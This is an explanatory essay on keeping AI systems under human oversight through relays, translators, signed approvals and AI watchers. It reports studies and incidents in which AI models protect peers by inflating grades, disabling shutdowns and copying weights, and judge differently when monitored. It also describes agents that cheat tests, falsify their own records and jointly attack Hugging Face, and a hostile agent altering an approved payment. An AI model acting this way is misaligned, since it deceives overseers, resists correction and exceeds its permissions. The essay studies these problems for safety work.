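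Ghafouri and Ferrara also asked the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader, but this restored almost nothing. People who read texts from the end of the chains rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well. The changes that made the message less informative may therefore also make a reader who has only the last version trust it more.

### Relays with orders to keep everything

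Some of this loss came from the instruction to share only the important parts, which requires leaving something out. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, instead told models to pass on complete briefs, each containing twelve invented facts such as deadlines and the names of people responsible. After six hops, a strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format. It kept all of them when Zeng told it to copy numbers, names and codes word for word. A much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%.

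The weak model's losses depended on the format. When it had to enter the facts under six fixed headings, it lost 20% of them at the first hop and only about 5 points more over the next five hops. When it wrote ordinary prose with instructions to be precise, it lost 4% at the first hop and about 14 points more over the next five. After six hops, prose had still preserved slightly more of the facts. Zeng suggests that a strong model could fill in the headings and weaker models could pass the form along, but did not test this.

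A relay that passes messages on faithfully also passes on their errors. In some of the weak model's chains, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name remained at the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The error did no detectable damage to the other facts, but nothing else in the brief could have revealed the right name. Redundant information would give a relay something to check. For example, if a message gives an outage's start time, end time and duration, a later reader can notice that one of them is wrong.

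These results apply to relays rather than translators, which have to change the wording. Zeng cites a 2026 study by Ao and co-authors in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and attributes the difference to stages that transformed the content instead of repeating it.

Capable models also sometimes omit a detail they have when passing on a message. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent had to tell a coding agent the name of the field in which a program would receive attached files. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each omitted the name for 4 of 18 programs. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never omitted it.

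A message can also mention a warning without making clear that it is binding. Suppose a reviewer at the power company writes, "Do not start until the hospital has tested its generators." The next AI summarises this as "generator test outstanding", and the AI that carries out the plan starts anyway. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied such handoffs in simulated office tasks. A reviewer correctly found that a problem, such as a missing approval, ruled out an action. Another model then wrote a handoff, and a third acted on it without seeing the full rules.

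The researchers collected 64 handoffs, most of which no longer presented the problem as binding. Models that acted on them took a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. This fell to zero when the researchers restored four pieces of information: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could provide it and what to do in the meantime. In a similar test, stating that the action was blocked was enough by itself. When the researchers added only the missing condition, models still took a forbidden action in 73.4% of cases.

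Some of the handoffs put deliberate pressure on the model, for example by treating approval as a formality, so these rates do not measure how often the problem arises by accident. A light summary made a quarter of the warnings less binding but led to no forbidden actions. Sun and colleagues also found that telling the acting model to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% but did not repair the handoffs. A company that checked only the final actions would miss the damaged record, and an AI without that instruction might later act on it.

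### Summaries of summaries

Some information is lost because no model in the chain recognises its importance in time. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. A world's rules fit in a 300-character note, and models that receive a note stating them almost always succeed. A chain of eight agents had to discover the rules, with each agent playing once and leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared the chain with a single agent that played eight times and remembered everything.

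All six models learned less in the chain. By the end, the chain had got about as far as a single agent gets in two and a half to four attempts. To find the cause, Liu changed what the agents and the note writers could read. The table gives the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models in the study, on the ten worlds where its chain fell furthest behind.

| What each new player has | Average score out of 5 |
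| --- | --- |
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played all along, so changing agents did not cause the loss. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered the score, but writing each note from the previous note lowered it by more than twice as much. The table probably exaggerates the benefit of the full record, because Liu picked the worlds where the loss was largest. The full record recovered 70% of the loss in those worlds, but about 61% across all 56 worlds. A weaker model recovered only 40% on its own ten worst worlds, partly because it was worse at summarising a long record.

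Telling agents to revise the previous note, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Longer notes helped, since they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain. With 1,500-character notes, GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the ordinary chain rose from 1.65 to 3.83.

Losing details in summaries is a particular danger for watchers. Suppose that over several months the central AI proposes five repairs, each of which weakens a different backup supply to the same hospital. Each repair looks harmless, so the monthly summaries leave them all out. If the author of the next summary reads only the last one, nobody will notice the pattern. The obvious remedy is to keep the original records and give them to whoever writes the next report. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) also supports keeping evidence attached to reports. When researchers removed parts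 of subordinate agents' reports to a lead agent, removing the supporting evidence reduced the lead agent's success most.

Original records take longer to read, though, and they help only readers who can understand them. The engineers at the power company could search old plans for the hospital's name, but they might not recognise a backup supply in a network model they cannot follow.

### Teaching a stronger model in steps

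People also have to send messages up to the central AI. One way is through training, in which people label examples and a model learns from the labels. If the central AI's work is too difficult for people to label correctly, it would have to learn what they mean from imperfect labels, which may not be possible.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used a weak model in place of people. They trained a stronger model on the weak model's labels, some of which were wrong. Researchers often measure how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels is recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% with correct labels, a strong model that scores 70% with the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. The strong model can outperform the weak one because it already has a good deal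 of knowledge about the task and need not copy every mistake.

Burns and colleagues also tried a method called bootstrapping, in which the weak model taught a slightly larger one, which then labelled examples for an even larger one. On chess puzzles, direct teaching brought less and less improvement as the difference in size grew, but with two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising. The researchers nevertheless concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough for models much smarter than their supervisors.

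Two studies found some benefit on other tasks. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examined cases in which a strong model appears to follow its weak teacher but misbehaves where the teacher lacks knowledge. Adding an intermediate model between them improved the strong model's results and reduced this behaviour somewhat, perhaps because the intermediate knew about some cases that the weak teacher did not. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a weak model taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then taught GPT-4o mini. The extra step gave some protection against the weak teacher's errors, but too many still reached GPT-4o mini.

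Later results are mixed. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak models to produce better labels. This often helped, but in its harder test, where the weak models learned only from easy examples, better labels from a very small model did not improve much larger students. The steps in the chess chain of Uzunoğlu and colleagues helped little until a filter removed doubtful answers.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that adding intermediate models between the teacher and the final student slightly lowered the student's score. In on-policy distillation, a student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities its teacher assigns to each word. The original teacher was the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which had first improved by trial and error. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 77.7% when it learned directly from this teacher and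 76.8% at the end of a chain of intermediate models. Longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The differences are small, but they mean that the gain on chess puzzles doesn't carry over to every training method.

Steps could work when students know something besides their teachers' labels. By the data-processing inequality, if each student knew nothing else, a longer chain could never add information about what the people at the bottom meant. A student that already knows chess can correct some of its teacher's mistakes. Its own knowledge helps less when the labels express a choice that only people can make, such as how much risk to the hospital to accept in order to restore a town's power sooner. A student that "corrects" such a label may be replacing people's judgement with its own.

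### Traits in data that does not mention them

Training can also pass on things that nobody meant to include. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors described an effect they call subliminal learning. In the set-up described by *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on the numbers, which contain no mention of cats. The student sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

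The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student were developed from the same trained network, called a base model. This is probably because a trait slightly changes many of the teacher's outputs, and only a student with nearly the same internal structure acquires the trait from those changes. The student has no other access to the teacher's preference, so by the data-processing inequality, the numbers must contain information about it. But a person reading the numbers would find nothing suspicious, and a filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing.

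*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model instead of changing all its existing ones. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid the problem by training differently. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA also explains the effect in the GPT models.

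Suppose engineers train the power company's translator on thousands of explanations written by the central AI, after checking that every one is accurate. If both systems started from the same base model, the translator might still pick up one of the central AI's traits, such as a tendency to play down risks. A watcher that reads the central AI's messages without being trained on them does not acquire traits this way, though the messages may still mislead it.

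The safest way to avoid subliminal learning would be to build the intermediary from an unrelated model or train it on explanations written by people. But a copy of the central AI has an advantage as a translator that reads activations, because models explain their own internal workings better than other models do. Developers could train one translator from a copy and another from an unrelated model, and have people investigate where the two translators' reports differ.

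## How a person's decision can reach its target unaltered

The models in the telephone experiments changed messages by accident, but an intermediary pursuing a different outcome may change one on purpose. Suppose the head of the power company postpones the central AI's plan and approves only one item in it, a payment of £40,000 to a cable supplier. She does this on her office computer, where an AI agent handles her messages. The agent changes the amount to £90,000 before sending her approval to the bank, which cannot tell that she approved a different amount.

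Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) work out in *I-HITL* what it takes for a person's decision to reach its target unaltered. "HITL" stands for "human in the loop", a person who must approve an AI's action before it takes effect. The "I" stands for "inalienable", meaning that the agent cannot take the approval away from that person.

### Three parties and one guarantee

The three parties are a human, the platform on which the agent runs, and the service that carries out the action she approves, such as a bank. All her messages to the service pass through the platform, which is a computer. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent is hostile and controls everything the platform displays, stores and sends. This assumption is pessimistic, but instructions hidden in an email can be enough to turn an agent against its user. They also assume that the service is honest and does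 exactly what she approved, and that the agent cannot physically press anything.

The protocol is meant to be "approval-binding": whatever the agent does, the service accepts an approval of a message only if the human saw a request containing that exact message and approved it. The protocol must also be complete, meaning that the service accepts a genuine approval when nobody interferes, because a service that refused everything would also be approval-binding.

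An ordinary confirmation button doesn't provide approval-binding. The platform writes the question, displays the button and reports the press, so the bank has to rely on the platform to know whether she pressed it and what she was agreeing to.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no exchange of messages between the human, the agent and the service can solve the problem. In any complete protocol, the service must accept a genuine approval. But the agent can run a software copy of the human's part of the protocol, send every request to the copy and have it answer yes. The service then receives exactly what it would receive after a genuine approval, so it accepts, even though the human never saw a request.

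The proof assumes that she and the service share no secret at the start. A password would not help much, because she would have to type it on the platform, and the agent would then know it.

### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature seems to be the obvious remedy, because it makes any change to a text detectable. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, each signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. The signer's computer uses the private key to calculate a signature from the text, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

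RSA, one of the approved methods, works with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "2", the computer raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 29 to the power of 3 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 2. If someone changed the message to "3", the check would fail. Real keys have hundreds of digits, so nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. For a long text, the computer signs a short digest calculated from it.

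A valid signature shows that the text came from someone with the private key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the text is true or complete, or that the signer understood it.

A digital signature doesn't show that the signer saw the text. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2000) wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that he had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever doing the calculation himself. His computer had done it, and he had to trust that it signed what he meant it to sign. A signature identifies the computer that signed but doesn't show whether that computer did what its owner intended. Keeping the key in a separate secure module doesn't help if the module depends on the untrusted computer to show the document and pass on the owner's answer.

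Schneier's remedy was a small hand-held computer with its own screen and keyboard. Security would then depend on that device rather than on the mathematics alone.

### Which connections the device needs

Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, worked out which arrangements allow a person to communicate securely with a remote server through a compromised computer. People can copy and compare messages but can't do cryptography in their heads, so they generally need help from something they trust. This may be a device, like those banks already give customers, or just a printed sheet of codes. The protocols in the paper never require a person to remember more than three items, apart from names.

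Basin and colleagues treated the device's own connections as either fully secure or insecure, and allowed it to share keys with the server from the start. Breckenridge and colleagues start without shared keys and distinguish four kinds of channel:

- On an insecure channel, the agent can read, change and add messages.
- On an authentic channel, it can read messages but can't change or add any.
- On a confidential channel, it can't read messages but can add its own.
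- A secure channel is both authentic and confidential.

They call the device a "trusted entity", which could also be a place, such as a bank branch. They prove that a protocol with the guarantee exists if and only if the trusted entity has a suitable connection to both the human and the service. On the human's side, either the device can show her something the agent can't read, or she can tell the device something the agent can't forge. On the service's side, either the service can send the device something the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something the agent can't forge. Without a suitable connection to the human, the agent can impersonate her to the device, and without one to the service, it can impersonate the device to the service.

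### Approving a payment

Before the first payment, the bank has to learn the device's public key. The device can create a key pair and send the public key to the bank over an authentic channel. If there is only a confidential channel from the bank to the device, the bank uses it to send a temporary private key. The device signs its own public key with that temporary key, and the bank accepts only a public key with that signature.

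The simpler of the two approval methods requires a device with a keypad that the agent can't operate. The office computer displays the request, and if she agrees, she types the whole message on the device, which signs what she typed. If the computer displayed the wrong sum, the signed message won't match the bank's request.

The other method requires a screen that the agent can't read:

1. The bank sends the request "Pay £40,000 to Hartley Cables" to the device by way of the office computer.
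2. The device chooses a new code, say 483912, stores it with the request and shows both on its screen.
3. She agrees, so she types the request and the code on the office computer, which passes them to the device.
4. The device finds this pair in its records, signs the request and returns the signature to the bank through the office computer.
5. The bank checks the signature with the device's public key and makes the payment.

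If the agent changes the sum to £90,000 before the request reaches the device, she sees £90,000 on the screen and doesn't type the code, so the agent never gets the code for that payment. If it changes the sum after she has typed the code, the device refuses to sign because it has no record of that code for £90,000. If it changes the signed request, the request fails the bank's check.

The proof treats codes as impossible to guess. A real six-digit code gives the agent a one-in-a-million chance per guess, or about one in a thousand over a thousand guesses, so the device should use longer codes or lock after a few failures. Each request also needs a unique number, or the agent could use one approval twice.

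A person can reasonably type in a payee and a sum, but not thousands of switching steps. A device with a trustworthy screen and a physical button lets them read the request and approve it without typing. Both parts are necessary. With a security key that has a button but no screen, they must rely on the office computer to show what they are approving, which is the weakness Schneier saw in the secure module.

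### What protection costs the user

The bank must also be able to tell a real device from an imitation. Some devices can show that they created the key themselves by providing an attestation, a statement the bank can trace to the manufacturer. The attestation can also show whether the owner can copy the key.

Whether a key can be copied matters because the person may not want to keep giving approvals herself. She might give the agent a copy to save herself the trouble, and blame the agent if something goes wrong. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol "strong" if it prevents this and "weak" if it works only for a person who doesn't try to delegate. The same hardware can provide either kind of protection, depending on whether its owner can copy the key. Some hardware wallets, which store keys for cryptocurrency, let owners restore their keys from a recovery phrase. These keys give only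 weak protection, because the owner could enter the phrase into software the agent controls.

| Device | Protection | What people must trust | Cost to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware wallet with a key the owner can copy | Weak | The manufacturer, and the owner not to share the key | Buying and carrying the device |
| Hardware wallet or bank token with a key nobody can copy | Strong | The manufacturer | Carrying the device, and registering again if she loses it |
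| Phone with the Countersign app | Strong | Google or Apple, the phone's operating system and the app | A fingerprint or face scan for each approval, and registering again if she loses the phone |

Countersign, the researchers' own prototype for Android phones and iPhones, shows the request on the phone and signs it after the scan. People don't have to buy anything, but they have to trust more software than with a dedicated device. On an iPhone, the service can't check whether someone has tampered with the operating system. On Android, it can request a new check with each approval, but the check doesn't detect tampering that happened after the phone last started. Android used to have a feature in which secure hardware displayed the request and signed it, which would have removed much of this dependence on the phone's software. It was deprecated because few developers used it and it was expensive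 to maintain.

Strong protection could help regulators. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but, according to Breckenridge and colleagues, doesn't specify how to prove that the oversight took place. A signature from such a device would prove that a person approved an action, but not that she read what she was approving.

### When the service is the central AI

The guarantee covers forged approvals but not delivery, because the agent can delay or drop messages on every channel. If the power company's switches stay as they are until a signed approval arrives, a lost message has the same effect as a refusal. But if the repair is already under way and the head wants to stop it, the repair continues when the message is lost. A safer design would require a new approval for each stage, so that the work would stop if an approval didn't arrive.

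The assumption of an honest service matters even more. If the central AI controls the switches directly, it is the service, and it can ignore her "no" even when the message is perfectly authenticated. The protocol constrains the central AI only if something outside its control operates the switches and won't act without her signature.

Breckenridge and colleagues consider it an open problem to extend their approach to the infrastructure that runs the most advanced models, where an AI may be able to control its own oversight. They suggest starting with a service isolated from the AI, for example in protected hardware, and a trusted device outside the AI's reach. The manufacturer's keys would need the same isolation, because an attestation would prove nothing if an AI inside a phone company could use the keys the company uses to vouch for its phones.

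### Signed reports from the central AI

Signatures can also protect messages that come down from the central AI. If it signs its report on the hospital, a relay can't change "six hours" to "six minutes" without invalidating the signature. The head has to check the signature on a device she trusts, because a compromised office computer could display "valid" beside an altered report. The relay must also have no access to the central AI's private key, which takes some care to ensure if both run on the same servers.

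A translator has to change the wording, so the central AI's signature can't cover the translation. The translator can sign its own version and attach the signed original. The engineers then know who wrote each text and can compare any passages they understand. This makes the translator accountable for its version, but it doesn't help with knowledge that nobody can put into human terms.

An intermediary could also withhold one of ten signed reports. Numbering the reports would reveal the gap, but it wouldn't reveal a fact that the central AI left out of a report. For example, the central AI could sign a report that says "essential services will keep running" without mentioning that it doesn't count the hospital as essential. That report could mislead people even if the signature were valid and every intermediary relayed it honestly.

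NIST notes that the recipient of a signed report can later use the signature as evidence to a third party that the signer produced the text. If the hospital loses power, investigators can compare the central AI's signed forecast with what happened, and nobody can blame the relay for the wording. Signing deters false statements only if someone can detect them later and the central AI has a reason to care about being caught.

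### Approving what one does not understand

Breckenridge and colleagues do not address whether people understand a request or approve it by reflex. The plan for the grid is too long for a phone screen, so the device might show only a title and the plan's digest, a string of characters that means nothing to the head. By signing, she would approve thousands of steps she hasn't read. If she instead signed the two-page summary, somebody would have to decide which steps the summary permits, and an intermediary that decided this could change the outcome without altering the text she signed.

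Approving the steps one at a time has a different weakness. Steps that are harmless alone can together do what she has forbidden, as with the five repairs that each weakened a backup supply. If step 12 disconnects one of the hospital's two supply lines and step 840 disconnects the other, she may approve both, and each approval will be genuine. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do harm by reordering or holding back individually harmless messages, but leave this to the designers of each application.

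*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger for AI agents. When an agent asks for approval, the ledger restates what the user wanted and shows what the pending action, combined with earlier ones, would cause. It relies on trusted records of how those actions are connected. When the researchers used its monitor to block actions, far fewer unsafe effects occurred.

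At the power company, a ledger like this would show at step 840 that the hospital was about to lose its last supply line. But the ledger depends on a reliable account of the steps' combined effect, and for the grid that account would come from the network model her engineers can't follow.

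## Whether AI watchers judge other AIs impartially

The head of the power company could ask a watcher to look for faults in the plan, and a second watcher in case the first one overlooks something. Suppose each watcher misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, a fault gets past both only 1% of the time. If they always miss the same faults, it gets past both 10% of the time, and the second watcher adds nothing. In general, the chance that both miss a fault is

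p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where p is the share of faults each watcher misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation can be high even if neither watcher has any wish to help the central AI, because models that learned from similar data may have learned the same mistakes.

### Mistakes that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with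 13% by chance.

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture did so about 8 points more often. But accurate models also shared more mistakes, regardless of who built them. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the two models.

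Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. As with the honest AIs in Negozio's protocol, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time match on 82% of questions by chance. If the real figure is 91%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5:

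similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The researchers' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. They used it to compare 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, the watchers best able to follow a central AI will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

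Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of this. If the key to a question is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and most of an accurate model's recorded errors are of this kind. But two of the models that Goel and colleagues tested got only 41% and 51% of the questions right, which is far too many errors for mistakes in the key to explain.

### Leniency without a motive

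Goel and colleagues then tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves. Nine models, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to thousands of hard questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accurate models tend to resemble capable judges, so some of the higher marks were deserved. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

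One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama scored 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the leniency. To test that, they would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do this.

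Kim and colleagues propose that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. They used one model's answers as the key for marking the others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A watcher weaker than the central AI would therefore miss mistakes that both systems make and object where only the central AI is right. However, these judges didn't read any reasoning, and a watcher that reads a good explanation may recognise a right answer it could not have found itself.

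*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated an action as safer and more correct when they believed they had taken it themselves than when the same action had a neutral label. The effect was strongest when the model had just produced the action, and weaker when another model or a person had produced it. Developers who test a self-monitor on actions it did not produce may therefore overestimate how strictly it will judge its own.

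### How many opinions a panel is worth

If ten watchers approve the plan, the head of the power company might think she has ten opinions. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The study used 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.8. The panel still did better than any of its members.

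Other tasks give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families decided how the sentences in each pair were logically related. The panel was equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges, and no weighting of the votes could raise this to three. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges comparing pairs of answers was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

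That difference matters most when the panel is unanimous. As a rough illustration, if a judge is right 80% of the time, one approval multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by four. Starting from even odds, ten independent approvals would raise them to about a million to one, but three and a half would raise them to only about 130 to one.

None of these panels had to find faults that a capable AI had hidden. An adversary that knew which faults all the judges tend to miss could use only those, and the panel would then do no better than a single judge.

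### When a bad report shuts down another model

A watcher may also hold back because of what its report will do to the AI it watches. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in this situation. Each worked at a fictional AI company, where it had to evaluate another AI agent or manage the server that held that agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the model followed its instructions, the other agent, its "peer", would be shut down or deleted, and nobody had told the model to protect the peer.

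*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, lists the six tasks.

| Task | What the instructions led to | How a model could protect the peer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade the peer's financial results | A grade of C, which triggered a shutdown | Give a better grade |
| Mark 20 of the peer's answers | A score below the shutdown threshold | Inflate the score |
| Mark the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Switch off the shutdown |
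| Mark the answers, sometimes under monitoring | The same, monitored or not | Mark honestly only under monitoring |
| Move recent files off an old server | The peer's older weights stay behind | Move the weights too |
| Delete files to free up space | The peer's weights disappear | Copy them to another server first |

The models learned about their history with the peer from company files or from a stored memory. The history was friendly (a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), mixed (5.2) or hostile (2.1).

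All eight models protected their peers in some way, even uncooperative peers, though they did more for friendly ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing to complete the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

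For the head of the power company, an open refusal is much less dangerous than a false report, because she can hand the job to someone else. The two highest figures also come from tampering and copying, so they don't measure how often a watcher would lie in a report. In the marking tasks, which are closer to a watcher's job, Gemini 3 Pro noted that accepting wrong answers would lift the peer above the threshold, then invented elaborate technical reasons for accepting them. The replication tested five of the models and found that they favoured peers in their evaluations, especially friendly ones.

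The exact rates are unreliable. In the replication, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model behind the service. More reasoning also changed the rates, making Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often and GPT-5.2 less often.

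### Loyalty, role-play or reluctance to do harm

Potter and colleagues don't know why the models behave this way. They suggest that the models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, overgeneralizing what they learned about avoiding harm, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models.

Prompt wording is another possible cause. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research, published in March 2026, on experiments in which models schemed to save themselves. The prompts had stressed the importance of achieving the goal, and when the researchers removed that language, the scheming dropped to almost nothing. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also repeated the file-copying task with software that companies use to run real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. This makes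 prompt wording a less likely explanation, but a model may still treat a story about another model in danger as fiction.

The most informative control came from the replication, which kept the work history and the task the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions. A separate check confirmed that the models had understood whether they were assessing a person or an AI. Loyalty among AIs therefore seems an unlikely explanation, and a general reluctance to harm a colleague seems a better one.

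That is better for people than a conspiracy would be, because an AI with no special loyalty to its own kind has no reason to side with the central AI against them. But it doesn't make the reports more accurate. If the watcher at the power company expects a bad report to lead to a shutdown, its report will be too lenient, whatever its motive.

Weaker models may sometimes protect a peer by accident. In one family of models, the smaller ones generally protected peers more, and the smallest often failed to look up its history with the peer until the researchers reminded it to. But accident can't explain the cases in which a model wrote down the conflict with its instructions and protected the peer anyway. An AI classifier found that Kimi K2.5 acknowledged this conflict and gave a reason for ignoring the instructions in 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved.

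Having a peer also changed how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time when it knew of a peer and 1% when it did not. A watcher tested alone may therefore behave differently once it works alongside the system it watches.

### What happened among OpenAI's agents in July 2026

All the peers in these experiments were fictional. In July 2026, real agents found one another during a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face's systems together. The test measured how well several of OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws, using tens of thousands of agents in separate environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

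Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. Some agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. While doing so, they noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used. One agent turned the service into a message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. In the end, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

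Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes in a summary that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents organised themselves much as a company would. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that came from the coordinator. Other agents recruited those that had little left to lose, and persuaded them to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the group.

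When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them soon joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that the group's research would be useful and that they should help their "peers". Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* cite one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to take no part.

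This is discouraging for anyone who plans to use several copies of one model as independent checks, because keeping the copies in separate environments doesn't guarantee that they will decide separately. The agents had separate environments and no intended way to communicate, yet many of them tried the same kind of cheating in the same place on their own. Once they could exchange messages, they acted as a group.

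The 90% figure overstates how readily agents join an attack, because it covers only agents that found the board and stayed on it. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never took part in it, though many may never have come across it. More than one model was also involved, so the incident does not clearly show how copies of a single model behave.

It is even weaker evidence about watchers. Every agent on the board had a task to pass and could gain from the same cheat, and nobody had asked any of them to report on the others. A watcher rewarded for finding faults would have had a reason to expose the board. An experiment would need to include such a watcher to show whether it would do so or find reasons to help its peers.

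### AI monitors in use today

The investigators themselves had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR calls these AI helpers "often-unreliable". The helpers found 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but missed others, including those of the agent that had started the board. Their answers also depended on how the investigators worded the question. They classified around 50% of agents as having an interest in tampering with their records under earlier, looser definitions, but 20% under a strict one.

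A post archived by The Code, apparently from one of the investigators, says they had no strong reason to believe the AIs would sabotage the investigation. Mistakes are enough to explain what the AIs missed, since the falsification was complicated and partly hidden. But an AI trying to protect another AI would have left similar gaps, so the number of missed cases can't be used to rule that out.

Kahn reports that companies are beginning to let one AI agent manage and assess the work of others. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the automated guardrails in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not assess the safeguards or check the report's claims, so this remains the company's own judgement. Even if it is right, product guardrails can't stop an agent in a test where they aren't running.

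OpenAI also admits in its report to a limit that better detection would not have removed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. A watcher's alerts protect people only if someone responds to them.

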